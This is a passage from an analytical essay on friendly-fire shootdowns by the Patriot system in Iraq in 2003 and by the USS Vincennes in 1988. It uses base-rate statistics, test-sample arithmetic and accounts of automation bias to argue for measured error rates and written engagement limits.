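In a hypothetical war, the same batteries, with the same error rate, face 300 enemy missiles and only 600 friendly sorties.

| | Iraq, 2003 | Invented raid |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles | 9 | 300 |
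| Friendly sorties | 41,000 | 600 |
| Friendly sorties per missile | About 4,600 | 2 |
| Expected false engagements at one per 20,000 sorties | 2.05 | 0.03 |
| Share of engagements that are correct | 81% | 99.99% |

The difference comes from the base rate, the share of each kind of object among all those present. In Iraq, before any sensor evidence, the odds that a given object was a missile were about 1 to 4,600. If a system engages every missile and only one friendly aircraft in 20,000, it is 20,000 times as likely to engage a given missile as a given friendly aircraft. Multiplying the two figures, as Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating odds on new evidence) requires, gives odds of 4.4 to 1 that a target the system engages is a missile, which is 81 per cent again. In the raid, the odds start at 1 to 2 and end at 10,000 to 1.

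A crew trained to trust the system would therefore almost never be wrong in the raid, but would be wrong nearly one time in five in Iraq.

The share of correct engagements can also mislead a commander who looks at nothing else. In the raid, a system that shot down one friendly aircraft in every nine sorties would destroy some 67 friendly aircraft, yet about 81 per cent of its engagements would still be correct. A commander needs the expected number of friendly losses, fN, as well as the percentage.

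Working backwards from a target accuracy gives the required error rate. For 99 per cent of engagements to be correct in 2003 traffic, the false-engagement rate would have to fall to about one in 450,000 sorties, some 22 times lower than the actual rate in the war.

### How much two shootdowns can tell

The estimate of one in 20,000 is rough because it rests on only two events. The same underlying risk could have produced one shootdown or four by chance. For a count of two, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 7.2 expected events. Over 41,000 sorties, that is between one false engagement in about 170,000 sorties and one in about 6,000. With nine missiles to engage, the share of correct engagements could then be anywhere from 55 to 97 per cent.

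The error rate also depends on the choice of denominator. The Defense Science Board pointed out that about 60 Patriot units were deployed, so there were millions of chances for a unit to observe a friendly aircraft. If every unit had seen every sortie, there would have been about 2.5 million observations and one shootdown for every 1.2 million. The same two losses give a rate of one in 20,000 sorties. A planner who multiplied the rate per observation by the number of sorties would therefore underestimate the losses by a factor of 60.

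The 41,000 sorties also include many flown after the F/A-18 was lost on 2 April, when Patriot crews needed the Air Force's permission for each shot. If the sorties were spread evenly over the 30 days from 20 March, about 19,000 had been flown by then. In that case, the rate while the batteries could fire freely was nearer one in 10,000. This figure does not account for the launchers that commanders had put on standby after the Tornado loss.

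The false-engagement rate reflects the software, the crew, the firing rules and luck together, so none of these figures is the error rate of Patriot's software. Riggs's sources spoke of false missile tracks appearing hundreds of times, and nearly all of them ended without a launch. The false-engagement rate can also change overnight if a commander changes an order.

The weakest part of the sum is that it also treats every sortie as equally risky. Suppose, with invented figures, that one sortie in 1,000 flies with a dead transponder, and that one in 20 of those aircraft descends towards a battery in a way that fits the missile criteria. If the battery fired at every such aircraft and at no others, 41,000 sorties would produce about two shootdowns, the same average of one in 20,000. But the risk would have fallen entirely on the pilots of those two aircraft, who would have been nearly certain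 to die.

This distinction matters when using the figure to plan another war. The same batteries would shoot down about 20 aircraft if ten times as many transponders failed, and none if planners moved the return route so that no aircraft descended towards a battery. Radar interference, the suspected cause of the F/A-18 loss, could also cluster the errors, with many false tracks around two badly placed radars and none elsewhere. When errors cluster, the true uncertainty is wider than an interval calculated as if they were independent.

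### What was likely to take off from Bandar Abbas

The same reasoning applies when people identify aircraft, as on the Vincennes. It starts with the probability that an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas was an airliner, before considering any radio reply, speed or height. Several sets of figures in the U.S. Department of Defense report can be used to estimate this probability, and the estimates differ widely.

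The investigators counted ten civil flights scheduled from Bandar Abbas on 3 July, but their list contains only six flight numbers. Flight 236, for example, appears three times, bound for Bandar Lengeh, Shiraz and Tehran, each time in a Boeing 737 leaving at 12.40. That looks like one aircraft making several stops, so six departures is a better count. The investigators also listed one F-14 patrol on each of the eight days before the shootdown. With six airliners to one patrol, the chance that a given departure was an airliner is 86 per cent.

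Including other military aircraft lowers the airliners' share. Iranian fighters flew 25 two-aircraft patrols between 2 and 15 June, nearly two a day. If those continued alongside the F-14 patrols, airliners made up about 68 per cent of departures, counting each patrol as one departure. Counting each fighter separately would lower the share further.

The time of day changes the answer more. Flight 655, scheduled for 0620Z, was the only civil departure due before 12.40. On three of the previous four days, the F-14 patrol was listed as starting at 0700Z. An aircraft that appeared over the runway at 0647Z could therefore have been an airliner running 27 minutes late or a fighter patrol starting 13 minutes early. Based on timing alone, the two were perhaps equally likely.

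A more patient analyst might have noticed that Flight 655 flew only on Sundays and Tuesdays. On the previous Sunday and Tuesday, 26 and 28 June, the F-14s had flown in the afternoon. This makes it more likely that the contact was the airliner, but two days are too few to establish a pattern.

The gunfight could also have changed the mix of traffic. During the battle of 18 April, eleven F-4s had scrambled from Bandar Abbas. With six scheduled airliners, eleven fighters would reduce the airliners' share to 35 per cent. The April battle was much larger, though, and left two Iranian frigates sunk or badly damaged, so it may exaggerate how many fighters a clash with gunboats would bring. On the other hand, the control tower had sometimes warned airlines of fighting in the strait. The Vincennes crew might reasonably have expected a battle to keep airliners on the ground, but nobody in the tower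 warned Flight 655.

| Basis for the estimate | Airliners' share |
|---|---|
| Six scheduled departures and one F-14 patrol a day | 86% |
| The same, with the patrols of early June added | About 68% |
| Departures due at around 0647Z | Perhaps half |
| Six scheduled departures and the eleven F-4s of 18 April | 35% |
| Aircraft that American ships challenged, 2 June to 2 July | 1.3% |

The last row is the worst guide to the traffic actually present, although it may have been the closest to the crews' experience. In June, the task force's ships issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But crews challenged the aircraft that already worried them and left most airliners alone. The air traffic control centre in Oman handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in the week ending 13 July. If traffic in June was similar, crews challenged about one airliner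 in 4,000.

That record shows crews were good at ignoring airliners in general. The investigators said this was because airliners that flew high and stayed away from Iran were fairly easy to identify. An airliner climbing out of a joint civil and military airfield in Iran was much harder to identify, and few of the 1,775 flights can have resembled it.

The starting odds also affect what a crew should conclude from new evidence. Suppose a real F-14 would produce a Mode 2 reading like the one that seemed to identify an F-14 half the time, and an airliner would produce one, through some stray signal, one time in 100. Starting from six airliners to one F-14, the reading makes an F-14 about 89 per cent likely. If radio ducting and an unmoved range gate raised the rate of stray readings to one in ten, the probability would be only about 45 per cent. These rates are invented, because nobody had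 measured the real ones. An operator who did not know how often the readout picked up another aircraft's reply could not have known how strongly the reading pointed to an F-14.

Even a correct identification would not have settled whether the aircraft was attacking. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the Iranian air force's most recent confirmed attack on shipping was on 2 February 1988, so none of the 125 challenges to military aircraft in June was followed by one. Ships had challenged seven F-14s in the second half of the month. Rogers had good reasons to think the gunfight made an attack more likely than on those earlier days, but the rate of attacks until then had been very low.

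### Sixty thousand passes without a mistake

Two wartime losses give only a loose estimate of the false-engagement rate, so it would be better to measure the rate before a war. The obvious test is to fly friendly aircraft past a battery, with its crew and wartime settings in place, and count the mistakes. Such a test has to be very large when errors are rare.

If the true error rate is f, the chance of n independent passes without a mistake is (1 − f)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below f, testers need enough clean passes to make that chance no more than 5 per cent. The number needed is very close to 3/f, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a rate of one in 20,000, that is about 60,000 passes.

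| Clean passes | Error rate they rule out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 or worse |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 or worse |
| 41,000 | About 1 in 14,000 or worse |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 or worse |
| 1.35 million | 1 in 450,000 or worse |

At 50 passes a day, 60,000 passes would take more than three years of daily flying, and a single mistake would raise the requirement to about 95,000. The test would also involve more flights than the 2003 war, which had 41,000 sorties. Even if the batteries had shot down no friendly aircraft in the war, that record would not have proved an error rate below one in 20,000. At exactly that rate, the coalition would have had about one chance in eight of losing no aircraft to Patriot, and might well have concluded that the system was safe.

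Far fewer passes are needed to show that a system's error rate is too high than to show that it is acceptably low. If the true rate were one in 20,000, a test of 300 passes would have only a 1.5 per cent chance of producing a false engagement. One mistake in a test that small is therefore strong evidence that the system is much worse than required, and dismissing it as an isolated incident is both a statistical and a management error.

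Testers can also avoid most of the 60,000 passes if they know which conditions are dangerous. In the invented case, aircraft with dead transponders descending towards a battery made up one sortie in 20,000, so random flying would produce only about three of them in 60,000 passes. A tester who switched off the transponder and flew that descent would find the fault on the first attempt.

After a repair, 300 clean passes on that descent would show that the battery misread fewer than one in 100 such flights. Only one sortie in 20,000 is of this kind, so the remaining risk from them would be below one in two million sorties. The method depends on a sound estimate of how often transponders fail. It also cannot find a danger that nobody has thought of, so some ordinary flying is still necessary.

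### What was tested on Aegis before 1988

The Vincennes crew had some relevant practice. Besides the May exercise near Clark Air Base, they had rehearsed escorting tankers in a February exercise with simulated Silkworm missiles, suicide aircraft and boats, and swimmers. The investigators' summary of the February exercise mentions no airliners. Neither exercise was designed to measure how often the crew would mistake an airliner for an attacker, and both were far too small to do so.

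Evidence about the Navy's formal trials comes mainly from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress. GAO's *Better Planning And Management Of Threat Simulators And Aerial Targets Is Crucial* (1983) warned that the services would deploy both the Aegis cruiser and Patriot before fully demonstrating their capabilities in representative combat conditions. The first Aegis cruiser, USS Ticonderoga, was going to sea before anyone had shown that it could defeat a supersonic sea-skimming missile, because no suitable test target existed. The Pentagon replied that its testing was adequate overall and disputed GAO's findings about completeness.

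The auditors reviewed equipment that imitated the enemy, such as jammers and target missiles. Their review is therefore good evidence that the tests were unrealistic, but it does not establish how the testers had treated airliners. If the services struggled to pay for realistic enemies, they probably had even less reason to pay for realistic civilian traffic, since leaving it out would not make the weapon look worse.

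A later review, GAO's *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* (1988), came closer to the question. It appeared 23 days after the shootdown, although the fieldwork had ended in March. GAO examined six weapons, including the Aegis air-defence system for the new DDG-51 class of destroyer. It concluded that the operational testing was "not methodologically adequate" to establish whether the weapons were effective and suitable, and that the results tended to be better than the weapons would achieve in combat. Reports to Congress from the Pentagon's test office also tended to be too favourable.

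That September, GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) reported to Congress that officials had often changed test plans after approving them, making the tests less realistic in ways that favoured the weapon. It also found that the trials had not put people and equipment under enough simulated combat stress. The lack of stress may be the most important criticism for Aegis, since the ship's computers held the correct altitude but crew members reported the wrong one. Calm operators could have tracked every airliner perfectly in a trial, and the result would still have revealed little about what a crew would do in a gun battle.

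These conclusions cover the six weapons as a group, so they do not show which faults applied to Aegis. Time magazine said the system under review was the one American ships used in the Gulf, but GAO had studied the destroyer version, not the one on the Vincennes. On this evidence, there was no published basis for believing that the cruisers' false-engagement rate was low. Crowe wrote that the Gulf was one of the Navy's first experiences with Aegis in battle.

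### Patriot trials with friendly aircraft

Patriot's operational tests, by contrast, did reveal misclassified tracks before 2003. Neither Hawley nor the published summary of the Defense Science Board report gives the number of friendly passes or errors in those tests, so nobody outside the programme can calculate an error rate. A handful of errors would have been alarming in a few hundred passes, but might have been tolerable in a million simulated ones, depending on the traffic.

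The developers relied on operators to catch the software's mistakes, so the tests needed to measure how often operators did so, not just count passes. But according to Hawley, the Army's test planners treated soldiers' performance as a support issue rather than part of the system's performance. He also warns against testing with badly prepared crews. If the soldiers have not learned to use the equipment, testers cannot tell whether an error came from the software or from poor training, and the result is a poor guide to how other crews would perform. He calls this a "hollow test", borrowing GAO's term, because it meets the requirement to hold a test but produces no new knowledge.

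Two years after the war, Patriot's live tests were still mostly about hitting missiles. *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, a 2005 Pentagon test report, describes five firings between November 2004 and November 2005, all against targets standing in for enemy missiles. Crews hit the targets in three of them. In one of the failures, the battery fired an extra interceptor because it had wrongly registered a failed launch. These were sensible tests of whether Patriot could hit a missile, which is the h in the formula, but they could provide almost no evidence about f because there were no friendly aircraft on the range.

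The report recognised the gap and said testers needed simulators that could load the system with realistic numbers and types of targets, "including friendly aircraft", to judge how a whole battalion performed. These simulators feed artificial radar signals into real Patriot equipment. The report recommended buying one or two more as soon as possible and testing Patriot in joint exercises with many kinds of aircraft and sensors.

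A simulator could supply 60,000 passes in 150 runs if each run sent 400 friendly aircraft past the battery. Repeating one scenario 150 times would mostly test the same flights again, so the runs would need different routes, heights, transponder faults and radar positions. A simulator also reproduces interference between radars only if its programmers have modelled it, and Raytheon's trainer had failed to reproduce the false tracks of 2003. Joint exercises offer far fewer passes, but their radars and transponders can fail in ways that no programmer has foreseen.

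## Relying on the crew to catch the machine's mistakes

Weapons enter service with some faults undetected and others known but not fixed. Developers often expect a trained crew to notice when the computer is wrong. Patriot's developers knew the system could misclassify tracks and assumed the crew would notice, but according to Hawley the assumption "was never verified empirically during testing".

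For 99 per cent of engagements to be correct in the traffic of 2003, any further check by the crews would have had to stop about 22 of every 23 errors that got through, without also stopping shots at real missiles.

A crew's checking is much easier to test than the software, because testers can put a false track on the screen whenever they like. If a crew rejected about 70 false tracks in a row, the rule of three would give 95 per cent confidence that it accepts fewer than one in 23 as real. The testers would have to mix in real missile tracks, since a crew that never fired would also pass. They would also need to spread the false tracks over long, dull shifts, because operators who expect one every ten minutes are more alert than a crew in its third week of waiting.

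Hawley found that the Army's human-factors assessors kept examining controls, displays and symbols, and asking users for their opinions, long after the operators' main job had changed from running the system to supervising it. Questionnaires were a poor way to find out whether operators were missing the system's faults, since operators could not report missing a fault they did not know about.

### The Patriot Vigilance project

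The Army did not look directly at the problem until after the shootdowns. In 2004 Major General Vane sent an email asking how to make operators vigilant at the right moment. Hawley recalls that Vane described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Vane was also troubled by what he called the operators' "absolute trust in automation". The Patriot Vigilance project was named after his complaint about vigilance.

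Through the summer and autumn of 2004, Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed people around Fort Bliss who knew the system, and watched crews train and operate. By Hawley's account, Vane wanted to know how the air-defence branch had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable, not to get another reconstruction of what each operator had done. The team briefed him that October.

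They traced the shootdowns to "undisciplined automation", which means automating tasks without working out how this will affect the people who remain. Patriot's designers left the operators to deal with whatever the computer could not handle. But neither designers nor testers paid much attention to what those tasks were, whether anyone could do them, how to train people for them, or how reliable the computer and crew would be together.

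Two things made this worse: the classification fault, which users either had not heard about or had not acted on, and what a board of inquiry called a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". After Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991, the branch taught its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.

Training did little to correct this. The Army taught crews to fight an air battle much as it taught them to pack up and set up the battery, by repeating a routine until they could do it well. Evaluators then tested the same routine, so crews and commanders took good scores as proof of readiness for combat. The Army's board criticised these "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the battery control stations and battalion coordination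 centres, where the firing decisions were made. According to Hawley, the Army had cut both training and crews' experience level after the 1991 war.

The last step in the team's model is automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on a machine's output. Operators stop looking for errors and do what the computer recommends. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if regulations require human control and someone is sitting at the console.

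This history is plausible, but the team could not establish how much each step contributed, because they studied two failures closely and had no matched group of successful crews for comparison. Hawley had also warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. The warning counts in his favour, since a warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened, but it also means he came to the project with an explanation in mind.

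The Army's boards and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training. The culture Hawley describes made an error more likely, but the officers of Alpha Battery, who belonged to the same branch, checked the track of the second F/A-18 and held fire.

### A reason to fire without trusting the computer

A crew might also shoot for reasons other than misplaced trust. Bertuccelli was puzzled that crews kept using automatic mode despite false targets, apparently without becoming more cautious or losing faith in the system. He suggested that they might not see losing an aircrew as comparable to losing thousands of civilians. He estimated that failing to fire at a real missile could kill thousands of people, and firing at a friendly aircraft fewer than ten.

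Suppose a missed missile would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken shot would kill ten. Let p be the probability that the track is a real missile, and assume that an interceptor always works. Holding fire leads to 1,000p deaths on average, and firing leads to 10(1 − p). Firing is the better choice whenever p is above 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent. An operator who accepted those figures would shoot even if he thought nine out of ten of the computer's missile identifications were wrong.

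The answer changes when the missile threatens only the battery. If, for illustration, five soldiers are at risk on the ground and two airmen are in the aircraft, firing is better only when p, the probability that the track is a missile, is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were defending themselves against a supposed anti-radiation missile, so they had more reason to hold fire on a doubtful track than a crew protecting a city would have had. Commanders who want operators to hold fire on doubtful tracks therefore need to decide how much doubt is enough and tell them, because teaching crews that the software makes mistakes will not by itself change what they do.

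### When the computer was right

The Vincennes crew made almost the opposite mistake by reporting a false altitude when their computers had the correct one. If automation bias had led the officers to believe the readouts in front of them, it would have saved the airliner.

The crew of the Vincennes trusted one another instead. The air-warfare adviser told U.S. Department of Defense investigators that he had "reacted to people" he had worked with and knew to be reliable. He passed on the tactical information coordinator's reports that the aircraft was descending. The coordinator, who thought the inexperienced officer in charge of the air-defence team was weak, had begun to act as the team's leader. He feared that the gunfight was distracting the senior officers from the aircraft, so he repeated his reports in every gap on the voice circuit, and towards the end he was reportedly yelling.

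That circuit was meant for a few coordinators, but operators at many other stations had joined it. The traffic degraded it so badly that the crew had to keep switching between two circuits. The adviser also handled the ship's radio communication with the task force commander for both the air and the surface battle. Fogarty thought this had reduced the adviser's ability to assess the aircraft for himself.

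Three other crew members supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending. Crowe pointed out that they might not have reached that conclusion independently. If they had heard it on the circuit first, their agreement was not further evidence of a descent.

The computer did make one of the crew's errors more credible, because the F-14 tag on the large screen did not show that it came from a single IFF reading. If the display had shown who made the identification and on what evidence, the officers would have had a reason to question it.

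### "Scenario fulfilment"

Fogarty could not reconcile the tapes with the testimony, so he asked the Navy for medical help. A psychiatrist and a physiologist arrived in Bahrain after the formal hearing had closed. Fogarty asked them whether conditions aboard the ship had affected the crew's ability to perceive the data and pass it on.

The team suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation: a person already convinced of what is happening unconsciously rejects information that does not fit, and may misperceive it so that it does. By this explanation, the coordinator perceived a dive because he was sure he was watching an F-14 attack, and an attacker would dive. The team wrote only that the concept could seem to apply. Fogarty was a little firmer, writing that the coordinator "appears to have distorted data flow" after hearing the Mode 2 report.

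The idea explains why the error made the aircraft look more threatening, since a man expecting an attack would be likely to err in that direction, but it does not explain the timing. The coordinator had heard the F-14 report at about 0650Z, yet Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was some 15 miles away, more than three minutes later. Perhaps the coordinator came to believe the aircraft was attacking only as it came within weapons range, but nothing in the evidence confirms this.

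It also doesn't explain why others with the same belief read the figures correctly. At 0651Z someone aboard the Vincennes warned an "Iranian fighter" at 7,000 feet, and a minute later another warning to a fighter gave its altitude as 9,000 feet. Both altitudes matched those in the ship's computers. Whoever prepared the warnings believed the aircraft was military but still reported that it was climbing.

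Fogarty also suggested that a crew member may have confused range with altitude. That mistake could happen without unconscious distortion, because a number called out without a unit over a crowded circuit is easy to misinterpret. Stress could have contributed to either error.

Dotterway, who gave stress less weight, blamed a lack of negative feedback, the engineering term for a signal that counters an error and brings a system back under control. Her explanation is useful even if her theory of a second aircraft is wrong. Several people repeated that the airliner was descending, and nobody had the job of checking that report against the computer before the captain fired. Crowe, who defended the crew's conduct, wrote that nobody can double-check every piece of data in battle. But he wanted a senior air-warfare officer to confirm important reports, especially any that changed the picture just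 as the captain was about to fire.

### What experiments can show about a crew under fire

Fogarty and Crist both called for research into how stress affects the crews of complex warships. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris write that the Office of Naval Research began the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme in response to the Vincennes shootdown and the attack on the Stark. They describe a self-paced trainer that grew out of the programme.

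Researchers on the programme built a six-workstation laboratory that imitated an Aegis cruiser's combat information centre. Teams defended a ship in simulated air-warfare scenarios while the researchers varied the workload and the ambiguity of the contacts and recorded what each member did. As in the Gulf, the officers had little time and evidence that fitted more than one explanation.

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that experienced decision makers were "not well served" by what the Navy then had in baseline tests of busy peacekeeping scenarios close to shore. Experienced officers elsewhere struggled with the same kind of problem, which is evidence that the Vincennes crew were not simply worse than others.

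The team then designed a prototype display around two ways officers reason. They either recognise a familiar pattern and act on it, or build an explanation that accounts for the evidence. The display was meant to set out the evidence for competing explanations, so that an officer who believed he was watching an attacker would also see what did not fit. On the Vincennes, the most important such evidence would have been the aircraft's steady climb. The baseline tests showed that officers needed this kind of help, but not that the new display would have prevented a shootdown.

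Automation bias has its own line of experiments. In a typical study, volunteers monitor several instruments with help from a computer that is nearly always right. The experimenters then make the computer miss a problem, or give bad advice while the correct readings stay in view, and count how often the volunteers overlook the problem or follow the advice. Hawley relies on a 1997 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley for his account of how people misuse automation.

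The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed bad advice from a machine, as volunteers do in some experiments. Those volunteers can find the right answer by checking another instrument, but the crew had almost nothing else to check. A sceptical crew might also have fired, so the decision to fire is weaker evidence of bias than it first appears.

Laboratory work has an advantage over an inquiry because experimenters know what the aircraft really was and can run the same scenario with many teams, changing only the display or the training. An inquiry cannot rerun the Vincennes engagement with altitude shown on the large screens.

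Fear and boredom are harder to reproduce in a laboratory, where participants face no risk of dying or of killing 290 people by mistake. In a related experiment, team training clearly changed how well teams performed, but the researchers found no conclusive effect from the stress they applied. The stress may have been too mild to matter, so the result is not evidence that combat doesn't affect crews. Participants also know that something will happen before the session ends, whereas a Patriot crew may wait for weeks. Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect anyone to stay vigilant through a long uneventful period.

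Poor results in the laboratory are therefore more informative than good ones. There is little reason to expect experienced officers who misread a contact safely ashore to do better in combat, while a correct reading ashore shows only that the task is possible.

### Four conditions for counting on a crew

A crew is a safeguard only if it has independent information, time to use it, practice with false alarms, and authority to hold fire. Each of these addresses a different way the crew can fail.

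Information is independent if it could be right when the computer is wrong, as an air controller's list of returning flights could be. The crew's time to decide is the time left after the alert appears, minus the time they need to find the information and stop a launch. Practice has to include false alarms that look real. Hawley reports that the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot training to contain "unbriefed surprises", and Bertuccelli lists false targets among the things that console simulators did not train crews for. An operator has authority if he can hold fire without expecting punishment and the controls will do what he intends.

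The table applies these conditions to the three shootdowns.

| Condition | Flight 655 | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | The correct altitude was on the consoles, but little could settle the aircraft's identity | Almost none, with no data link and no Mode 1 codes | Speed data one tab away; the other opinions came from the same kind of system |
| Time to use it | 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of descent and the decision to fire | One minute or under ten seconds, depending on the account | None at Echo Battery once a launcher was ready; enough at Alpha Battery |
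| Practice with false alarms | No recorded exercise with airliners | None in training | Many false tracks in the field, but no lessons in recognising them |
| Authority to hold fire | Yes, and the captain had already used it once | Yes, though training favoured a quick shot | Yes in principle, but the system probably fired before anyone used it |

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were in the worst position to catch the machine's mistake. Even perfectly alert operators would have had only a silent transponder and a missile symbol to go on. More vigilance would have helped only if it had led them to wait or to call the neighbouring battery. Calling this a case of blind trust does not explain what else the crew could have trusted.

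The Vincennes crew were much better placed to catch the altitude error than to discover that the aircraft was an airliner. The captain and his adviser had the information and authority to correct the altitude, and twenty seconds was plenty of time to look at a readout, but they lacked a practised habit of checking a colleague's alarming report against the computer. An officer did suggest that the aircraft might be an airliner, but he had no quick way to prove it. Correcting the altitude would have removed one reason to fire but left the aircraft's identity unresolved.

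In the F/A-18 case, the crews had more experience of false tracks than any training course had given them, but nobody had taught them which reading separated a false track from a real one. If the accounts of Hawley and Riggs's sources are right, authority also failed, because the officer who ordered the launchers readied had nothing more to decide after that.

The test can also show what to fix. A data link would have given the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado information it lacked. The adviser on the Vincennes already had the relevant information on his screen and needed a rule requiring him to look at it. Giving every crew the same course on automation bias would have addressed neither problem.

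### What the extra seconds cost

The strongest objection to relying more on people is that they may not have time to respond to a missile. Hawley accepts that a large salvo could overwhelm operators approving every shot, and adds that operators who distrust the computer too much could also prevent it from intercepting missiles, so that some would get through.

Bertuccelli's timings give a rough idea of where that point lies. Suppose a missile's flight lasts three minutes and an interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach it. Detecting the missile takes 20 seconds and preparing the interceptor another 20, which leaves two minutes for checks. In that time, one officer could check twelve missiles that arrived together if each track took 10 seconds, or two if each took 60. If the radar picked up the missiles late, as Hawley's figure of under ten seconds implies, he could check one at most.

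In Iraq, the batteries engaged nine missiles over several weeks, so crews rarely faced large salvos. A short delay to check a lone track would have added little risk against most of these missiles, although a crew that detected one late might have lost its only chance to fire. Checking is also more worthwhile in such a war because alerts are fewer and more often false than in a heavy raid.

This suggests letting people approve each shot while there are few tracks, and switching to automatic fire when a raid has too many to check. Patriot already had both modes, so the main changes would be to the orders for using them and to how everyone was told which was in force. This would not work if the number of tracks on the screen alone triggered the switch. After Lieutenant White's death, fifteen missiles reportedly appeared on Echo Battery's screen. Riggs's sources believed these were friendly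 aircraft, and they could have triggered the switch to automatic fire.

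## Writing the limits down

A usable limit specifies a quantity, who measures it, and what must happen when the measurement is outside the allowed range. A warning such as "Use with caution near civil traffic" gives a watch officer nothing to check.

The sample sheet below covers one Patriot battery or one warship for one watch. Its numbers are illustrative, and a real staff would replace them with measured ones. The first line would give the engagement mode, the state of the launchers and who may change either. According to Hawley, the officer who readied the launchers before the F/A-18 was hit either did not know the mode or had forgotten it.

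Most breaches of a limit lead to one of two restrictions. Under "confirm", an officer approves each shot after reading the target's speed and height from the console. Under "hold", the crew do not fire at that kind of target until another unit agrees, based on its own evidence.

| Condition | Limit | Who checks it, and how | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly and civil traffic | This month's expected flights within reach, times the measured false-engagement rate, come to less than 0.01 | Air operations staff count the flights and testers supply the rate; having no rate counts as a breach | Confirm |
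| Threat types in theatre | The firing criteria fit only weapons that intelligence places within range | The intelligence officer compares the criteria with the threat list every week | Narrow the criteria; Confirm until then |
| Links to headquarters | Voice and data both work, with no gap longer than a minute | An operator sends a test message every 15 minutes | Confirm |
| IFF codes | The crew have loaded every military code in use and hold the day's civil codes | An operator interrogates a known aircraft after each change of codes | Hold, except against ballistic missiles |
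| Air routes and airfields | No route descends through the missiles' arcs, and no working airfield is within 15 minutes' flight | An airspace planner lays the routes over the arcs whenever either changes | Move the route or the unit; Confirm until then |
| Other radars nearby | No unexplained tracks in the past 24 hours | The crew log them, and headquarters compares all units' logs daily | Confirm, and warn the other units |
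| Crew qualification | This watch rejected at least 19 of the last 20 false tracks in its drills, and fired at the real ones | An outside examiner, every month | Add a more senior officer; Confirm until then |
| Competing tasks | Nobody who identifies aircraft is also fighting another battle or running another radio net | The commander, whenever a new task begins | Hold |
| Time to decide | The crew have twice as long as their checks took in the last drill | The commander times a drill for each threat | Move away, or get a senior commander to accept the risk in writing |

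At the 2003 rate of one false engagement in 20,000 sorties, the traffic limit would allow 200 sorties a month, whereas the coalition flew 41,000 in 30 days. The weapon can still fire when the limit is exceeded, but a person has to look at each target before a launch.

Much of the information for such a sheet existed in 2003, but in different places. UPI (2003) reported that more than 1,000 aircraft a day were flying over Iraq along "airborne highways". Lieutenant White described these routes in his last e-mail home and wrote that avoiding Patriot missiles was one of his main concerns. Planners had already drawn the routes, so someone could have laid the missile arcs over them.

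*Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an information paper by a Major Douglas for the Army's air-defence school, notes that Patriot units in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan did not share reports of anomalies with one another. One unit's log of false tracks was therefore no use to the others. The paper also says that the units' focus on a standard qualification test limited their ability to carry out their assigned missions, and that few people understood the settings loaded into Patriot or how these affected the air battle. An ordinary certificate would be a poor check on the crew, so the specimen requires a result against false tracks.

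### An hour before each shot

The next table applies the sheet to the three shootdowns as things stood an hour before firing. "Breached" means a limit had already failed and somebody could have checked it. "Late" means the problem appeared only in the last minutes, and "unseen" means nobody on the spot could detect it.

| Condition | Vincennes, 0554Z | Battery that hit the Tornado, 2248Z | Echo Battery, before the F/A-18 |
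|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | **Breached:** no measured error rate for airliners | **Breached:** errors in exercises, but no published rate | **Breached:** the same, and the Tornado was already lost |
| Threat types | Within: F-14s were at Bandar Abbas | **Breached:** criteria based on missiles worldwide | Within: Iraq was firing ballistic missiles |
| Links | Within; a 28-second gap came later | **Breached:** equipment still in transit | Within, as far as the coordination centre |
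| IFF | **Late:** the tower gave the airliner its code for that flight | **Breached:** no Mode 1 codes. **Unseen:** the Tornado's dead transponder | Not known |
| Routes and airfields | **Breached:** a joint airfield within 75 miles | **Breached:** a return route planned without regard to Patriot's arcs | Probably breached: Navy jets flew home within the battery's reach |
| Other radars | **Unseen:** ducts that could carry a parked aircraft's reply | Probably breached: false tracks in Kuwait before the invasion | **Breached:** false tracks reported hundreds of times |
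| Crew | **Breached:** coordinator qualified only on the job | **Breached:** no training on false alarms | **Breached:** no lessons in recognising false tracks |
| Competing tasks | **Late:** a gunfight from 0643Z | Within | Not known |
| Time to decide | **Breached:** about ten minutes' warning at most | Not known: accounts differ, and no drill time is public | **Late:** none once a launcher was ready |

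The entry for the ship's position at 0554Z is an estimate. When the airliner appeared 53 minutes later, the Vincennes was 47 miles from the airfield. At 30 knots it could have covered about 27 miles in that time, so at 0554Z it was at most about 75 miles from the airfield. From that distance, an aircraft at the airliner's final speed would have needed about ten minutes to come within ten miles of the ship. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the Vincennes was one mile west of the airway's centreline when it fired.

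The source for Patriot's errors in exercises is Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. A Joint Forces Command spokesperson told him that Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 evaluation, and that an April 2002 exercise had again produced simulated engagements of friendly forces. These results justified measuring Patriot's error rate, which two exercises are too few to establish.

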